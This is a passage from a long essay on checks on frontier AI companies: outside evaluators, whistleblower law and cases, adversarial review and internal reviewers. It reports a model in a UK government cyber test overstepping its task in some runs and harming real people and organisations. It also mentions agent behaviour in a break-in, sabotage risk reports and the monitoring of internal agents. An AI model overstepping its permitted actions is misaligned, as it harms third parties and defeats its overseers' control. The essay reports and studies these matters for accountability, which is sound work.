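Anthropic has said it is also using SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and is in early discussions with others, including Hugging Face. Using several evaluators would partly answer the complaint about METR's size. It could also let a company favour the most lenient of them, which is why Brundage and colleagues want standard contracts.

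OpenAI's published arrangements with METR mostly concern a particular model or incident. METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before its release in November 2025 and later did the same for GPT-5.6 Sol. It has also tested how well OpenAI monitors its internal agents, and carried out a brief independent investigation of their behaviour in the Hugging Face break-in. METR has run pilot risk assessments with Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon too. Its pre-release evaluations can affect how a company launches a product, but METR may see little of how the company makes its decisions. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators on its own, although Amodei wanted every frontier company to do so.

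The White House Accord on Super Intelligence might spread the practice. According to Anthropic, the companies that signed it pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. A pledge worded that way would still let a company choose its own evaluator, limit what the evaluator sees and veto the results. The pledge makes it harder for a signatory to refuse all outside evaluation, but how useful that evaluation is will depend on the contracts.

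Government testers depend less on the companies. On 4 August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models for the British government, published its own report on an incident during a test of Claude Mythos 5, though the account embarrassed both Anthropic and AISI. AISI had asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and its actions affected real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, which was its usual practice then but no longer is, and the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models were switched off. The result therefore doesn't show how often a customer would see such behaviour.

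Anthropic then analysed the transcripts itself and published its analysis on 23 October, alongside a further independent report from AISI. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the purpose was to understand what the behaviour revealed about the model's alignment. The company was responding to evidence that outsiders had produced and that it did not control.

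METR can also reach people in government. It works with AISI and gives technical help to the European AI Office. On 30 September its president described AI agent incidents to a US Senate subcommittee (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026). An AI company employee would have more to lose by giving such testimony.

### Can a threshold replace the question of whether to stop?

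Of the three test questions, evaluators have come closest to addressing whether to pause. METR has published judgements on how dangerous Anthropic's models are and whether they have crossed a threshold, both of which matter to that decision. METR's two reviews of the August report cover misalignment and automated research, but not the section in which Anthropic weighs the benefits of its work against the risks and decides to continue.

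These reviews barely cover withdrawing a product. METR concentrates on catastrophic risk, and the 2025 pilot was not meant to cover harms such as politically biased content. If the employee worried about lonely chatbot users raised the problem with a METR evaluator embedded at the company, the evaluator might have unusually good access but would probably have no mandate to investigate it.

The reviews address the leadership only indirectly. METR asked in 2025 whether anyone had blown the whistle, and Amodei wants embedded evaluators to check that companies keep their commitments. These checks could turn up evidence of misconduct, but they don't involve asking whether an honest chief executive has chosen the wrong strategy.

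It may seem unreasonable to expect outside evaluators to judge whether a company should stop. They can measure whether it has crossed a given threshold, and people who disagree about the benefits of AI can still agree on the answer. Whether it should stop depends on what its rivals would do, what good the technology might bring and how much risk people ought to accept. METR's staff have no special authority to settle those questions for everyone else.

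A threshold can help if the company has agreed beforehand what happens when it is crossed. Suppose two companies both set a threshold at a doubling of research speed. The first promises to publish an explanation if it crosses the threshold, and the second promises to halt training until an outside body approves its safeguards. An evaluator could make the same measurement at both companies and find that both had crossed, but the finding would halt training only at the second.

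Anthropic is now closer to the first company. It no longer promises to pause unilaterally when its safeguards fall behind its models, and it can revise its own thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the policy changes since the previous report. The update may have been justified, since METR had complained in May that Anthropic was overlooking acceleration short of full automation.

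METR's November findings show how different the two questions can be. METR thought that Anthropic's July models might have crossed the early warning threshold and that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. These findings are consistent because an early warning is supposed to come before the danger. Anthropic could accept both findings and carry on, but a company that should not carry on could do the same.

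## Whistleblowing: what insiders can report and what the law protects

Employees already have the inside access that an outside evaluator needs the company's permission to get. In the standard definition, from Janet Near and Marcia Miceli (1985), whistleblowing is when a current or former member of an organisation discloses "illegal, immoral, or illegitimate practices" to someone who may be able to act. The law is usually narrower, protecting people who report that a company has broken a rule or created a particular danger. But in September 2026, the best-known dissenters from AI companies were mostly saying that the companies' lawful plans were a mistake.

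### Where disclosures fail

To succeed as a whistleblower, an employee has to notice a problem, document it, choose where to report it, be believed, withstand the employer's reaction and get somebody to act.

Employees detect more corporate fraud than most of the groups whose job is to find it. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees accounted for 17% of detections, auditors for 10% and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) for 7%. These figures cover only frauds that were detected, and the same economists later estimated that about two-thirds never are. Employees also tend to see only their own part of the company, as OpenAI's employees did before the Hugging Face break-in.

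Documenting a problem is risky because the best evidence usually belongs to the employer. Copying files may breach a confidentiality agreement and give the company a defensible reason to dismiss the employee, but without copies, the employee may have only their memory to dispute the company's records.

Most people then report internally, if they report at all. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch (2020) analysed more than a million reports made through hotlines and similar systems at about a thousand listed US companies. In a summary for Harvard Business Review, they wrote that a one-standard-deviation increase in use of the system was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% less paid in settlements over the next three years. Companies that listen to staff may be better run in other ways, so the hotlines may not have caused the difference. Still, the result makes it hard to argue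 that many complaints are a sign of a bad company, and a board should probably be concerned if its hotline receives no reports.

Whistleblowers are more likely to be believed if the listener can check their claims without relying on the people they accuse. HBOS's directors had no way to do this when Paul Moore warned them about the bank's growth, and the inquiry that followed concentrated on his dismissal.

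Retaliation seems to be common, although the figures are rough. In 82% of the cases where Dyck and colleagues could name the employee, that person said they had been fired, had quit under duress or had lost significant responsibilities. But the sample leaves out employees whose managers thanked them and fixed the problem. In a 2020 survey of ordinary workers by the Ethics & Compliance Initiative, a US research group, 79% of Americans who had reported misconduct said they had suffered retaliation, up from 44% in 2017. Such a large jump in three years suggests that the answers depend heavily on circumstances or on what people count as retaliation.

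Laws against retaliation have not always helped much. Richard Moberly (2007) examined more than 700 decisions from the first three years of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's whistleblower protections. Employees won 3.6% of cases at the first stage and 6.5% of appeals. Moberly found that officials had read the law narrowly, and sometimes wrongly, to employees' disadvantage, though some of the claims were surely weak.

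What happens after a report depends on whether the recipient has power and a reason to use it. Andrew Call and colleagues (2018) compared US enforcement actions over false financial accounts that involved a whistleblower with those that didn't. When a whistleblower was involved, regulators started proceedings sooner and penalties were higher. This may be partly because whistleblowers are drawn to the worst cases, but insiders also know where to look for evidence.

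### Paying people to report

Some US laws pay whistleblowers a share of what the government recovers. False bills to the government make these rewards widely available in health care, where Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. Philip Berger and Heemin Lee (2022) studied the rewards for reporting securities fraud that the Dodd-Frank Act introduced in 2010. They found that accounting fraud fell at companies newly exposed to rewards, relative to companies whose staff could already claim them under state laws.

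Jeffrey Butler, Danila Serra and Giancarlo Spagnolo (2020) tested financial rewards for whistleblowing in a laboratory experiment, where participants could report a manager's lawbreaking at a cost to themselves. The rewards made participants more likely to report and did not noticeably weaken their other motives. When other people could judge them for reporting, participants reported more if those people understood the harm and less if they didn't. This suggests that public judgment may discourage insiders from reporting unfamiliar dangers.

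Whistleblower rewards would be hard to transfer to AI safety. An SEC whistleblower can receive 10% to 30% of penalties above $1 million. California's main AI safety law caps most penalties at $1 million per violation, so a 30% share would be at most $300,000 per violation. If an employee was certain to lose $2 million in shares by reporting and had a one in ten chance of a reward, the reward would have to be $20 million to cover the expected loss. Reporting a dangerous but lawful strategy would earn no reward, because there would be no penalty to share.

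### Theranos and Facebook

Theranos, a Californian company, said it could run many blood tests on a few drops from a finger. Tyler Shultz and Erika Cheung, two young employees, saw its devices fail. John Carreyrou's *Bad Blood* (2018) describes an experiment with 247 blood samples, 66 of them known to be positive for syphilis. The devices found 65% of the positives on the first run and 80% on the second, but the company's validation report gave the figure as 95%.

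Shultz had unusually good access to the top because his grandfather, the former secretary of state George Shultz, was a director. But when he wrote to the chief executive, Elizabeth Holmes, in 2014, her deputy sent an insulting reply, and he resigned. His grandfather sided with Holmes. Theranos' lawyers later pursued the younger Shultz, and his parents spent more than $400,000 on his defence.

He had also asked New York's health department, under a false name, about how Theranos handled a compulsory accuracy check. An official replied that the practice he described would be cheating. Cheung wrote to the federal laboratory regulator in September 2015, and inspectors arrived within days. In January 2016 the regulator said the laboratory's failings put patients in immediate jeopardy. Theranos then voided two years of results from its devices, and in 2022 a jury convicted Holmes of defrauding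 investors. Internal channels had failed, but once a complaint reached the right regulator, inspectors could compare the laboratory's records with an existing standard and order it to stop.

Frances Haugen had far more evidence, but her disclosures had a much less definite result. Haugen, a product manager at Facebook, copied tens of thousands of pages before leaving in May 2021 and gave them to The Wall Street Journal, the SEC and Congress. A slide from 2019 read, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." Facebook had studied the question and kept the uncomfortable answer private.

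Facebook disputed the meaning of the documents, not their authenticity. It pointed out that some of the research had involved only 40 teenagers, and that on most of the topics in one survey, more struggling girls said Instagram helped than said it hurt. No rule limited how many teenagers Instagram could make unhappy, and no regulator could order it withdrawn. Haugen's lawyers had to tell the SEC that Facebook had misled its *investors*, because the SEC could punish that. Facebook paused its plans to launch a children's version of Instagram but kept the main product.

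The leak may also have made later research harder. Haugen had found much of the material on an internal network open to most of the staff. In October 2021, Facebook told employees that it was making some discussion groups on safety and elections private, according to The New York Times. Meta's virtual reality researchers later alleged that lawyers had begun to screen their studies, which Meta denies. If managers respond to a leak by limiting research, the company can stop studying problems that it would previously have studied without publishing the results. Theranos had less room to avoid such research because the law required laboratories to test their accuracy.

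That does not make Haugen's decision a mistake, because parents and legislators learned something they could not have learned otherwise, and Facebook's secrecy was already a problem. But after someone leaks a company's research, its later studies will probably be harder to find.

### OpenAI's exit terms and the "Right to Warn"

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, told a Senate hearing that September that the agreement also barred them from telling anyone it existed, according to San Francisco Public Press. The employees who knew most about OpenAI therefore had a strong reason to keep quiet, and outsiders couldn't tell that they had promised silence to keep their shares.

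Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's exit papers, risking shares that *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) values at nearly $2 million. After the story broke, OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested shares and would not do so. It removed the terms from its exit papers and released most former staff from them. Sam Altman said he had been unaware of the threat to vested shares and was embarrassed by it, but Vox then published company documents bearing his signature that allowed the company to take shares back.

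OpenAI backed down within days, a good result for a protest with little legal support. The terms were already public, so the company had little to lose by retreating. That July, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements had also discouraged staff from reporting to regulators.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Six of them were anonymous. They asked AI companies to:

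- stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism over risks
- set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body
- support a culture of open criticism
- not retaliate against staff who go public with confidential information about risks after other channels have failed

The last request is the boldest because it would sometimes protect leaks. The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were insufficient because many of the risks they worried about were not yet illegal.

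Retaliation remains hard to prove. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety, according to Sayidali and colleagues. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male colleague, which she denies. Neither outsiders nor her former colleagues can tell who is right, and those colleagues still have to decide whether to raise objections of their own.

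### The resignations of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had helped train models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that AI developers sincerely think their technology could wipe out humanity this decade. He said neither company was acting responsibly. He said OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood but were "locked in a race to get there first" (Fortune, 2026).

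Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. He gave this as a reason to believe him, since he no longer stood to gain from a higher valuation. He still owned shares in OpenAI, a rival, but he had criticised OpenAI too. He told Axios he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead of competitors, but he feared it would, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners.

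Joe Benton, who had led a safety research team at Anthropic, had left about two weeks earlier to join METR. He had planned to explain his decision eventually, but Coxon's resignation made him want to say more right away. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) writes that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety. He thinks a company could lose control of its systems without the public knowing, and wants stricter reporting of incidents and near misses. Josh Engels also joined METR, leaving Google DeepMind's AGI safety team. 刘 (2026) reports in *一边警告AI失控一边继续训练*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that Engels turned down offers from OpenAI and Anthropic and has long put the chance of losing control of AI above 20%.

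Unlike the people who resigned from OpenAI in 2024, Benton and Engels moved to an organisation that examines their old employers, where they can keep using what they know. But METR's critics complain that the field is small and closely connected, and a former Anthropic employee is not obviously the right person to judge Anthropic.

The three said little that would count as a secret. Coxon's most informative claim was that executives and senior researchers try to sound sensible in the press, but that he had heard the same people express fear in private. Outsiders cannot check private conversations, but Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. Hubinger still worked there, so a senior Anthropic employee could say in public that the work might kill everyone.

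Coxon's post had more than 115 million views by the next day. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #81*, describe a surge in public attention to AI risk, which grew when the companies' chief executives called for a slowdown. No company announced that it was stopping. Dario Amodei published his own call for a slowdown on 12 September, four days after Coxon resigned. Amodei may have been planning it for months, so the timing is weak evidence that the resignations changed his mind.

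### The law in late 2026

The table compares the main laws an AI company employee might rely on. New York's new AI safety law, the RAISE Act, has no whistleblower protections of its own, so employees there rely on the state's general labour law.

| Law | Who it covers | What they can report | Remedies | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Staff responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents; other employees only for breaches of the law | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law | Court orders, damages and legal fees; state fine of up to $10,000 | No publicly known case |
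| New York Labor Law, section 740 | Current and former employees, and individual contractors | A breach of the law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Reinstatement, back pay, and punitive damages for wilful retaliation | No publicly known case about frontier AI |
| EU whistleblower directive, applied to the AI Act since August 2026 | Workers, contractors, shareholders, directors, job applicants, and colleagues or relatives at risk | Breaches of the AI Act, including acts that defeat its purpose | Set by each member state; the employer has to justify a dismissal | No publicly known case |
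| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, proposed in the US Congress | Employees; a version attached to the defence bill adds contractors | A breach of federal law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security | Reinstatement, back pay and damages | None, as it is only a proposal |

SB 53 is the most specific of them. An employee has to show that reporting contributed to the company's action against them. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway, according to the text published by Counsel Stack (2025). This demanding standard could decide a case in which each side has a plausible story. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send the person who reports a monthly update, and share the reports with officers and directors at least every quarter. If a report accuses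 an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company need not share it with that person. On paper, this gives an employee a way to reach the board without going through the chief executive.

SB 53's definitions limit what insiders can report and who is protected. A catastrophic risk has to involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The harm must also come from a model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that hundreds of deaths at different times might not count, and that the definition leaves out even a huge cyberattack if a person directed it. It is also unclear who is "responsible" for these risks. The term could cover everyone who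 works on information security or only a few members of the safety team, and it excludes contractors, who often do the red-teaming.

Earlier drafts of the bill protected any employee, contractor or board member. Legislators narrowed this coverage in the first week of September 2025, shortly before the bill passed. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a campaign group that co-sponsored the bill, defended the compromise to San Francisco Public Press, saying companies had real trade secrets to protect. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy said that whistleblowers would need "a crystal ball" to prove how much damage a risk would cause. The final text is less strict than that, because it requires only reasonable cause to believe the danger exists, and the harm need not have happened yet. But employees still have to guess how a court will interpret that standard before they risk their careers.

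SB 53 does not explicitly protect employees who talk to the public, even in an emergency. LawAI also doubts that a $10,000 fine would deter a company with revenue above $500 million, though a successful lawsuit could cost much more. Luskin (2025) is critical of the law overall but credits it with requiring companies to tell employees about their rights. Starting in 2027, California's attorney general must publish yearly totals of the reports received, which should give the first reliable evidence of whether anyone uses the law.

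New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections, which Davis Polk (2026), a law firm, lists among its main differences from California's SB 53. The state's general labour law is less suited to AI than a new law could have been, but it is in some ways more generous than SB 53, since it has no threshold of 50 casualties and includes contractors. However, it protects people who work in New York, and many frontier AI staff work in California. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will let any member of the public report a critical safety incident, though the state may or may not review the report.

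The EU protects the widest range of people. It sometimes protects those who go to the press, but they generally have to show that official channels failed to act in time or that the danger is imminent. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises the most capable models, opened an encrypted channel for anonymous reports in November 2025. Someone in San Francisco can use it, but European law will probably do little for them if their employer there then dismisses them. The EU's whistleblower directive protects reports about breaches of EU law rather than dangers in general, but the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, so an employee could describe a neglected danger as a breach.

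Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the federal bill in May 2025. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues use the Hugging Face break-in to illustrate the gap that Grassley's bill would fill. An OpenAI employee who had foreseen the break-in and warned the government might have had no protection, because it is unclear whether anything illegal had happened by then. A separate draft, the Great American AI Act, also has whistleblower provisions, but it would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Whether it left employees better protected would depend on which state protections survived.

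### When the danger is the strategy

Coxon probably would not have counted as a whistleblower under any of these laws, though headlines called him one. He reported no breach and said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety. He trained models, so he may not have been responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents, as SB 53 requires. He also spoke publicly, while SB 53 protects reports to managers and officials.

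Benton would have had a better claim, since he led a safety team. He believes that AI companies may soon build systems that permanently disempower humanity, a harm well above the 50-casualty threshold. But he would have difficulty meeting the "specific" requirement, because his complaint is about an industry in which every company is under pressure to move too fast. He says himself that it "is not about one particular company", so an official who received it would have no specific act to investigate.

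The Whistleblower Protection Act, an older federal law that covers government employees, uses the same phrase, "substantial and specific danger", and shows how courts might handle this. It doesn't protect disagreement with a lawful policy decision unless the employee reasonably believes that the decision reveals such a danger or another listed wrong. Teresa Chambers, chief of the US Park Police, lost her job after telling The Washington Post in 2003 that her force was too small, a complaint her employer could call a budget dispute. But she had given details, including that a parkway had two officers on patrol instead of the recommended four and that accidents had increased. A federal appeals court eventually treated the warning as protected, and she got her job back in 2011. In an earlier ruling in her case, the court had said that judges should consider how likely the harm is, how soon it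 might come and how serious it would be.

Chambers suggests that an AI researcher has a much better chance of protection when describing a danger than when giving an opinion about policy. An employee who thinks "We should not be racing" may be able to report instead that "We are about to train a model that our monitoring cannot follow, and here are the test results." That is probably also a better argument. Some objections to a strategy cannot be restated this way, because they concern what rivals would do or how much risk is acceptable, which test results cannot settle.

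Employees can also report a company for breaking its own promises. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks and forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and any employee can report a breach of either rule. If Anthropic had left its original promise to pause in place and then broken it, its staff could have reported the violation to the state. Because the company withdrew the promise in February 2026, staff who disagree with its decision not to pause no longer have that violation to report. Enforcing companies' promises may therefore discourage them from making definite ones, much as compulsory disclosure can discourage them from testing.

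SB 53 would not treat slow harm, such as a chatbot that seems to make people lonelier, as a catastrophic risk, even if an employee had excellent data on it. New York's law or the federal bill might protect the employee if they could show a substantial and specific danger to health. An employee who only thinks that an honest, law-abiding chief executive is wrong has no claim under any of the three.

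Protecting more speech would not easily fix this. If the law let any employee who disliked a strategy take confidential plans to a regulator, companies would share those plans with fewer people, as Facebook did with its research. The regulator would also have no authority to choose a different strategy.

But people who object to a strategy rarely need to reveal a secret, because the strategy is usually public. Coxon needed to be free to criticise his former employer, and to be able to afford it. The end of OpenAI's exit terms probably helped people like him more than any of the laws in the table. An employee who wants to make the same argument and keep the job still depends on the employer's tolerance. Hubinger evidently had Anthropic's in September, but Anthropic could withdraw it.

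## Adversarial review: assigning people to argue against the company

In adversarial review, a company assigns or invites people to argue that a plan or conclusion is wrong. Employees need less courage to object to the company's strategy when objecting is part of their job.

The best-known form is the devil's advocate, a group member whom the leader asks to argue against whatever the others favour. In a premortem, a team imagines that its plan has already failed and explains why. A standing review office employs specialists whose permanent job is to check other people's decisions. Some companies also run prediction markets, where staff bet on questions such as whether a project will finish on time, and managers see the odds but not the names of the people who doubt it.

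### Does the critic have to mean it?

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth has compared sincere dissent with assigned dissent. *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018) includes her account of an experiment in which each participant discussed a compensation case with other people, whose arguments the researchers had written in advance. Two agreed with the participant that the award should be low, and a third either agreed or argued for a high award. When the third person dissented, the arguments were always the same, but some participants believed the dissenter was sincere, while others knew that the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate.

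Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, report that the devil's advocate mainly led people to find more support for what they already thought. In a second experiment, they measured the number and quality of solutions people came up with, and varied what participants knew about the devil's advocate's real opinion. The sincere dissenter did better than every version of the devil's advocate, including one whose real opinion matched the assigned argument. Playing a part seems to weaken an argument even when the speaker believes it. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth explains that nobody can really argue with someone who is pretending.

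Listeners also learn less from an objection they knew was coming. For example, if directors think a plan has a 20% chance of being seriously flawed, an objection from a devil's advocate who objects to every plan should not by itself change their estimate. An objection from a colleague who objects to 80% of flawed plans and 20% of sound ones should raise it to 50%.

Nemeth's experiments measured ideas, not decisions in real companies, and an assigned critic may still be better than none. Charles Schwenk (1990) pooled laboratory studies and found that people made better decisions after hearing a devil's advocate than after hearing only an expert's recommendation. But a company that already employs sincere dissenters would probably do better to give one of them time and data than to ask a loyal colleague to pretend to disagree. Nemeth says that even a mistaken challenge to a unanimous majority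 frees other people to disagree.

### Premortems

Nobody has to be the lone critic in a premortem, because everyone criticises the plan at once. Collins's *The premortem* sets out the procedure Gary Klein described in 2007. The leader briefs the team on the plan, then announces that it has failed spectacularly. Each person writes down every possible reason for the failure, including ones they would normally be too polite to mention. They take turns reading out one reason each, starting with the project manager, who later uses the list to strengthen the plan. In one of Klein's examples, a previously silent team member said that some military planning software would not run well on field laptops. The developers knew of a shortcut that would fix this but had been reluctant to mention it.

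The research Klein cited is weaker than he made it sound. Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington (1989) found that people gave about 30% more reasons for an event when they imagined it had certainly happened than when they considered that it might happen. Klein wrote that this improved their ability to identify reasons *correctly*, but Collins points out that the researchers never assessed whether the reasons were any good.

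Later experiments did look at quality. Gallop and Bischoff (2016) gave teams totalling 101 experienced programme managers and engineers 45 minutes to find the risks in fitting a new fuse to a torpedo. Judges found that the premortem teams identified more risks that were both creative and plausible than teams that brainstormed. The premortem teams were also better at spotting the rare, severe problems that people had missed in the real case the exercise was based on. In Peabody's *Improving Planning* (2017), teams of army cadets made fewer fouls in field exercises after a premortem than after a standard military evaluation of their plan, and took no longer. In a second experiment, however, a premortem produced no more reasons or solutions than asking people to imagine the worst case.

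Premortems also make people less confident in their plans. Veinott and colleagues (2010) asked 178 students to assess a lockdown plan for swine flu. A premortem reduced their confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing its pros and cons. But after they proposed solutions, their confidence recovered more than any other group's, so a team could finish a premortem feeling better about a plan it ought to drop. *Premortem* (Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, 2020) reports a similar fall in confidence among 53 students. A second small experiment in the paper found no difference between people working in groups and people working alone, which suggests that a company could collect answers on a sensitive subject privately.

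Premortems can also lead people to blame outside causes, a problem that matters more when the question is about a company's own conduct. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) describes three studies and a pilot in which 2,345 people predicted sports results or set goals for themselves. The premortem made them less overconfident, but more likely to blame the imagined failure on things they couldn't control, such as luck or the weather. They were no more likely to do anything to improve their results. Staff at an AI company who imagined a disaster could similarly blame a reckless rival or a slow government.

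### What employees will bet on

*Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013) studies markets at Google, Ford and Koch Industries. Such markets appeal to companies because they might draw out bad news that employees would not give their managers, a problem the paper explains by citing Prendergast's work on yes men. Any Google employee could use artificial money to bet on whether the company would meet its quarterly objectives, and the best traders had a better chance of winning part of a $10,000 prize fund. If a contract pays 1 when a product launches on time, a price of 0.3 implies a 30% chance of an on-time launch.

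Ford's market predicted weekly car sales with a mean squared error about 25% lower than that of the company's expert, though the sample was so small that this could have been luck. Google's market beat estimates based on its product managers' judgement by a similar margin, and the statistical evidence for this was much stronger.

Google's employees were too optimistic, however, especially about whether projects would finish on time. Cowgill and Zitzewitz's estimates imply that contracts on success in those markets were overpriced by about 24 percentage points. People working on a project, and their friends, were more likely than others to bet on good news. The bias had largely disappeared by the end of the two-and-a-half-year period studied, as traders gained experience. An AI company's first market on the safety of its own model might therefore make the model look safer than it is.

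In one case, the market clearly influenced Google's managers. Google had failed for six quarters to hire a senior executive, and the market gave it little chance of succeeding. A manager joked at a company meeting about being "shocked and outraged by the lack of brown-nosing", then described changes to the search. Google filled the post that quarter.

Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of four other companies whose senior management shut down or limited a prediction market after it forecast problems with a project. One of those projects became a famous debacle, though they could not name it. They suggest that a chief executive may prefer a vaguer measure of a project that is likely to disappoint. More respectable possible explanations are that management already knew about the problems, or that an accurate forecast might have counted as inside information and restricted employees' share dealing.

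Google's market closed in 2011 for other reasons. Schwarz writes in *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google* that its creators wanted to launch it to the public, but gambling law prevented them. Schwarz started a second one in 2020, and about 15,000 employees had placed bets by late 2022. Most managers were supportive, but few would commit resources. Earlier, an executive at the self-driving car company Waymo had told Schwarz that forecasts of its safety measures would help divisions communicate, and that this conflicted with his division's goal of restricting such information. Anthropic had also launched an internal market by the summer of 2024, with a "focus on decision-makers".

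### Columbia

NASA employed safety specialists to question its decisions, but they did not prevent the loss of a second space shuttle, Columbia. About 82 seconds after its launch on 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. Analysts saw the impact on film the next day but could not tell how much damage it had done.

Engineers tried three times to have the military photograph the wing in orbit. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, tried to find out who had a formal requirement for the images. When nobody claimed to have one, she ended the effort, although the military had already begun to respond. Rodney Rocha, a NASA engineer, drafted an email calling the decision wrong and "bordering on irresponsible" but did not send it. Columbia broke up during re-entry on 1 February, killing all seven people on board. Investigators concluded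 that another shuttle might have been able to rescue the crew if NASA had discovered the damage early enough.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) drew explicit parallels with Challenger, with help from Diane Vaughan, who had joined its staff. Foam had broken off on more than 80% of the 79 flights with usable images, and NASA had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. Engineers again had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, this time without the photographs that might have proved it. Managers were also under pressure to finish a stage of the International Space Station by February 2004. The shuttle programme paid for much of the safety staff's work, and those staff said little at the important meetings they attended.

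The board proposed an independent technical authority to control the shuttle's technical requirements and decide on every exception to them. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedules or costs.

NASA opened an engineering and safety centre in 2003 to run independent tests and analyses. In 2005 it made its chief engineer the technical authority, working through specialists in particular disciplines. It later moved much of this authority to its field centres, where engineers reported to the centre's director rather than to programme managers. NASA also began inspecting the heat shield in orbit on every flight, so engineers no longer had to argue for pictures of it.

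The new arrangements faced a hard test in June 2006, when Christopher Scolese, the chief engineer, and Bryan O'Connor, the head of safety, formally recommended against launching Discovery because more foam might come off. Michael Griffin, NASA's administrator, overruled them, reasoning that the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged. They accepted his decision without appealing, and Discovery flew safely that July. One safe flight doesn't prove Griffin right, but he knew about the objections when he decided, whereas the officials who approved Challenger's launch had never heard the engineers' advice.

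### Anthropic's internal reviewers

Anthropic's internal critics have access that Columbia's engineers lacked. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) names two internal reviewers, Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger. Anthropic published their review alongside METR's. According to Anthropic (2025), the reviewers' team could read everything the company removed from the public version and had to comment on whether the removals were appropriate. Anthropic kept this arrangement for a later report under its 2026 policy.

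Ziegler and Hubinger's team agreed that the risk was very low but doubted some of the argument and evidence. Bowman and colleagues write that drafting the report and working with both sets of reviewers led them to substantially revise their account of how a model might cause harm. The process also supported changes to training meant to keep a model's written reasoning honest and easy to monitor. Bowman's team did not accept every criticism, and they published rather than wait to resolve all the disagreements.

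Few companies publish criticism by named employees. It is hard to dismiss Hubinger as just playing a role, since he later agreed publicly that AI could kill everyone. Anthropic also gave METR a draft of an internal review of one of its 2026 risk reports, so an outsider could see what at least some insiders objected to.

But reviewers who check an argument can miss what it leaves out. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a gap that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report left out. For 11 months, a software setting turned off both blocking and logging by Anthropic's bioweapon filters on the platforms where contractors rated and tested its models. Roughly 50,000 people had access. Anthropic later searched the conversations and found no clearly concerning misuse, but it raised its February risk assessment from very low to low.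 A premortem that began "Someone has used Claude to make a weapon, and our filters did not detect it" might have been more likely to find the gap than a careful review of the report's reasoning.

### Claude's review of Anthropic

The August 2026 report includes a review by Claude. Anthropic gave a copy of Claude Mythos 5 access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented or left out what the company knew, or redacted too much of it. The review took 24 minutes. Claude began by stating its conflict of interest as a Claude model reviewing an assessment of Claude models, and called the text candid and largely faithful.

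The Next Web reports three criticisms:

- One section was "more reassuring than the full record supports".
- A mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and some evaluations had leaked into the training data.
- Anthropic had completely redacted one of the most informative incidents about its models' alignment, although it could have published a less detailed version.

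Claude also disclosed that the decision to raise the risk level "was genuinely contested inside the company". Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said that, with more time, the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail.

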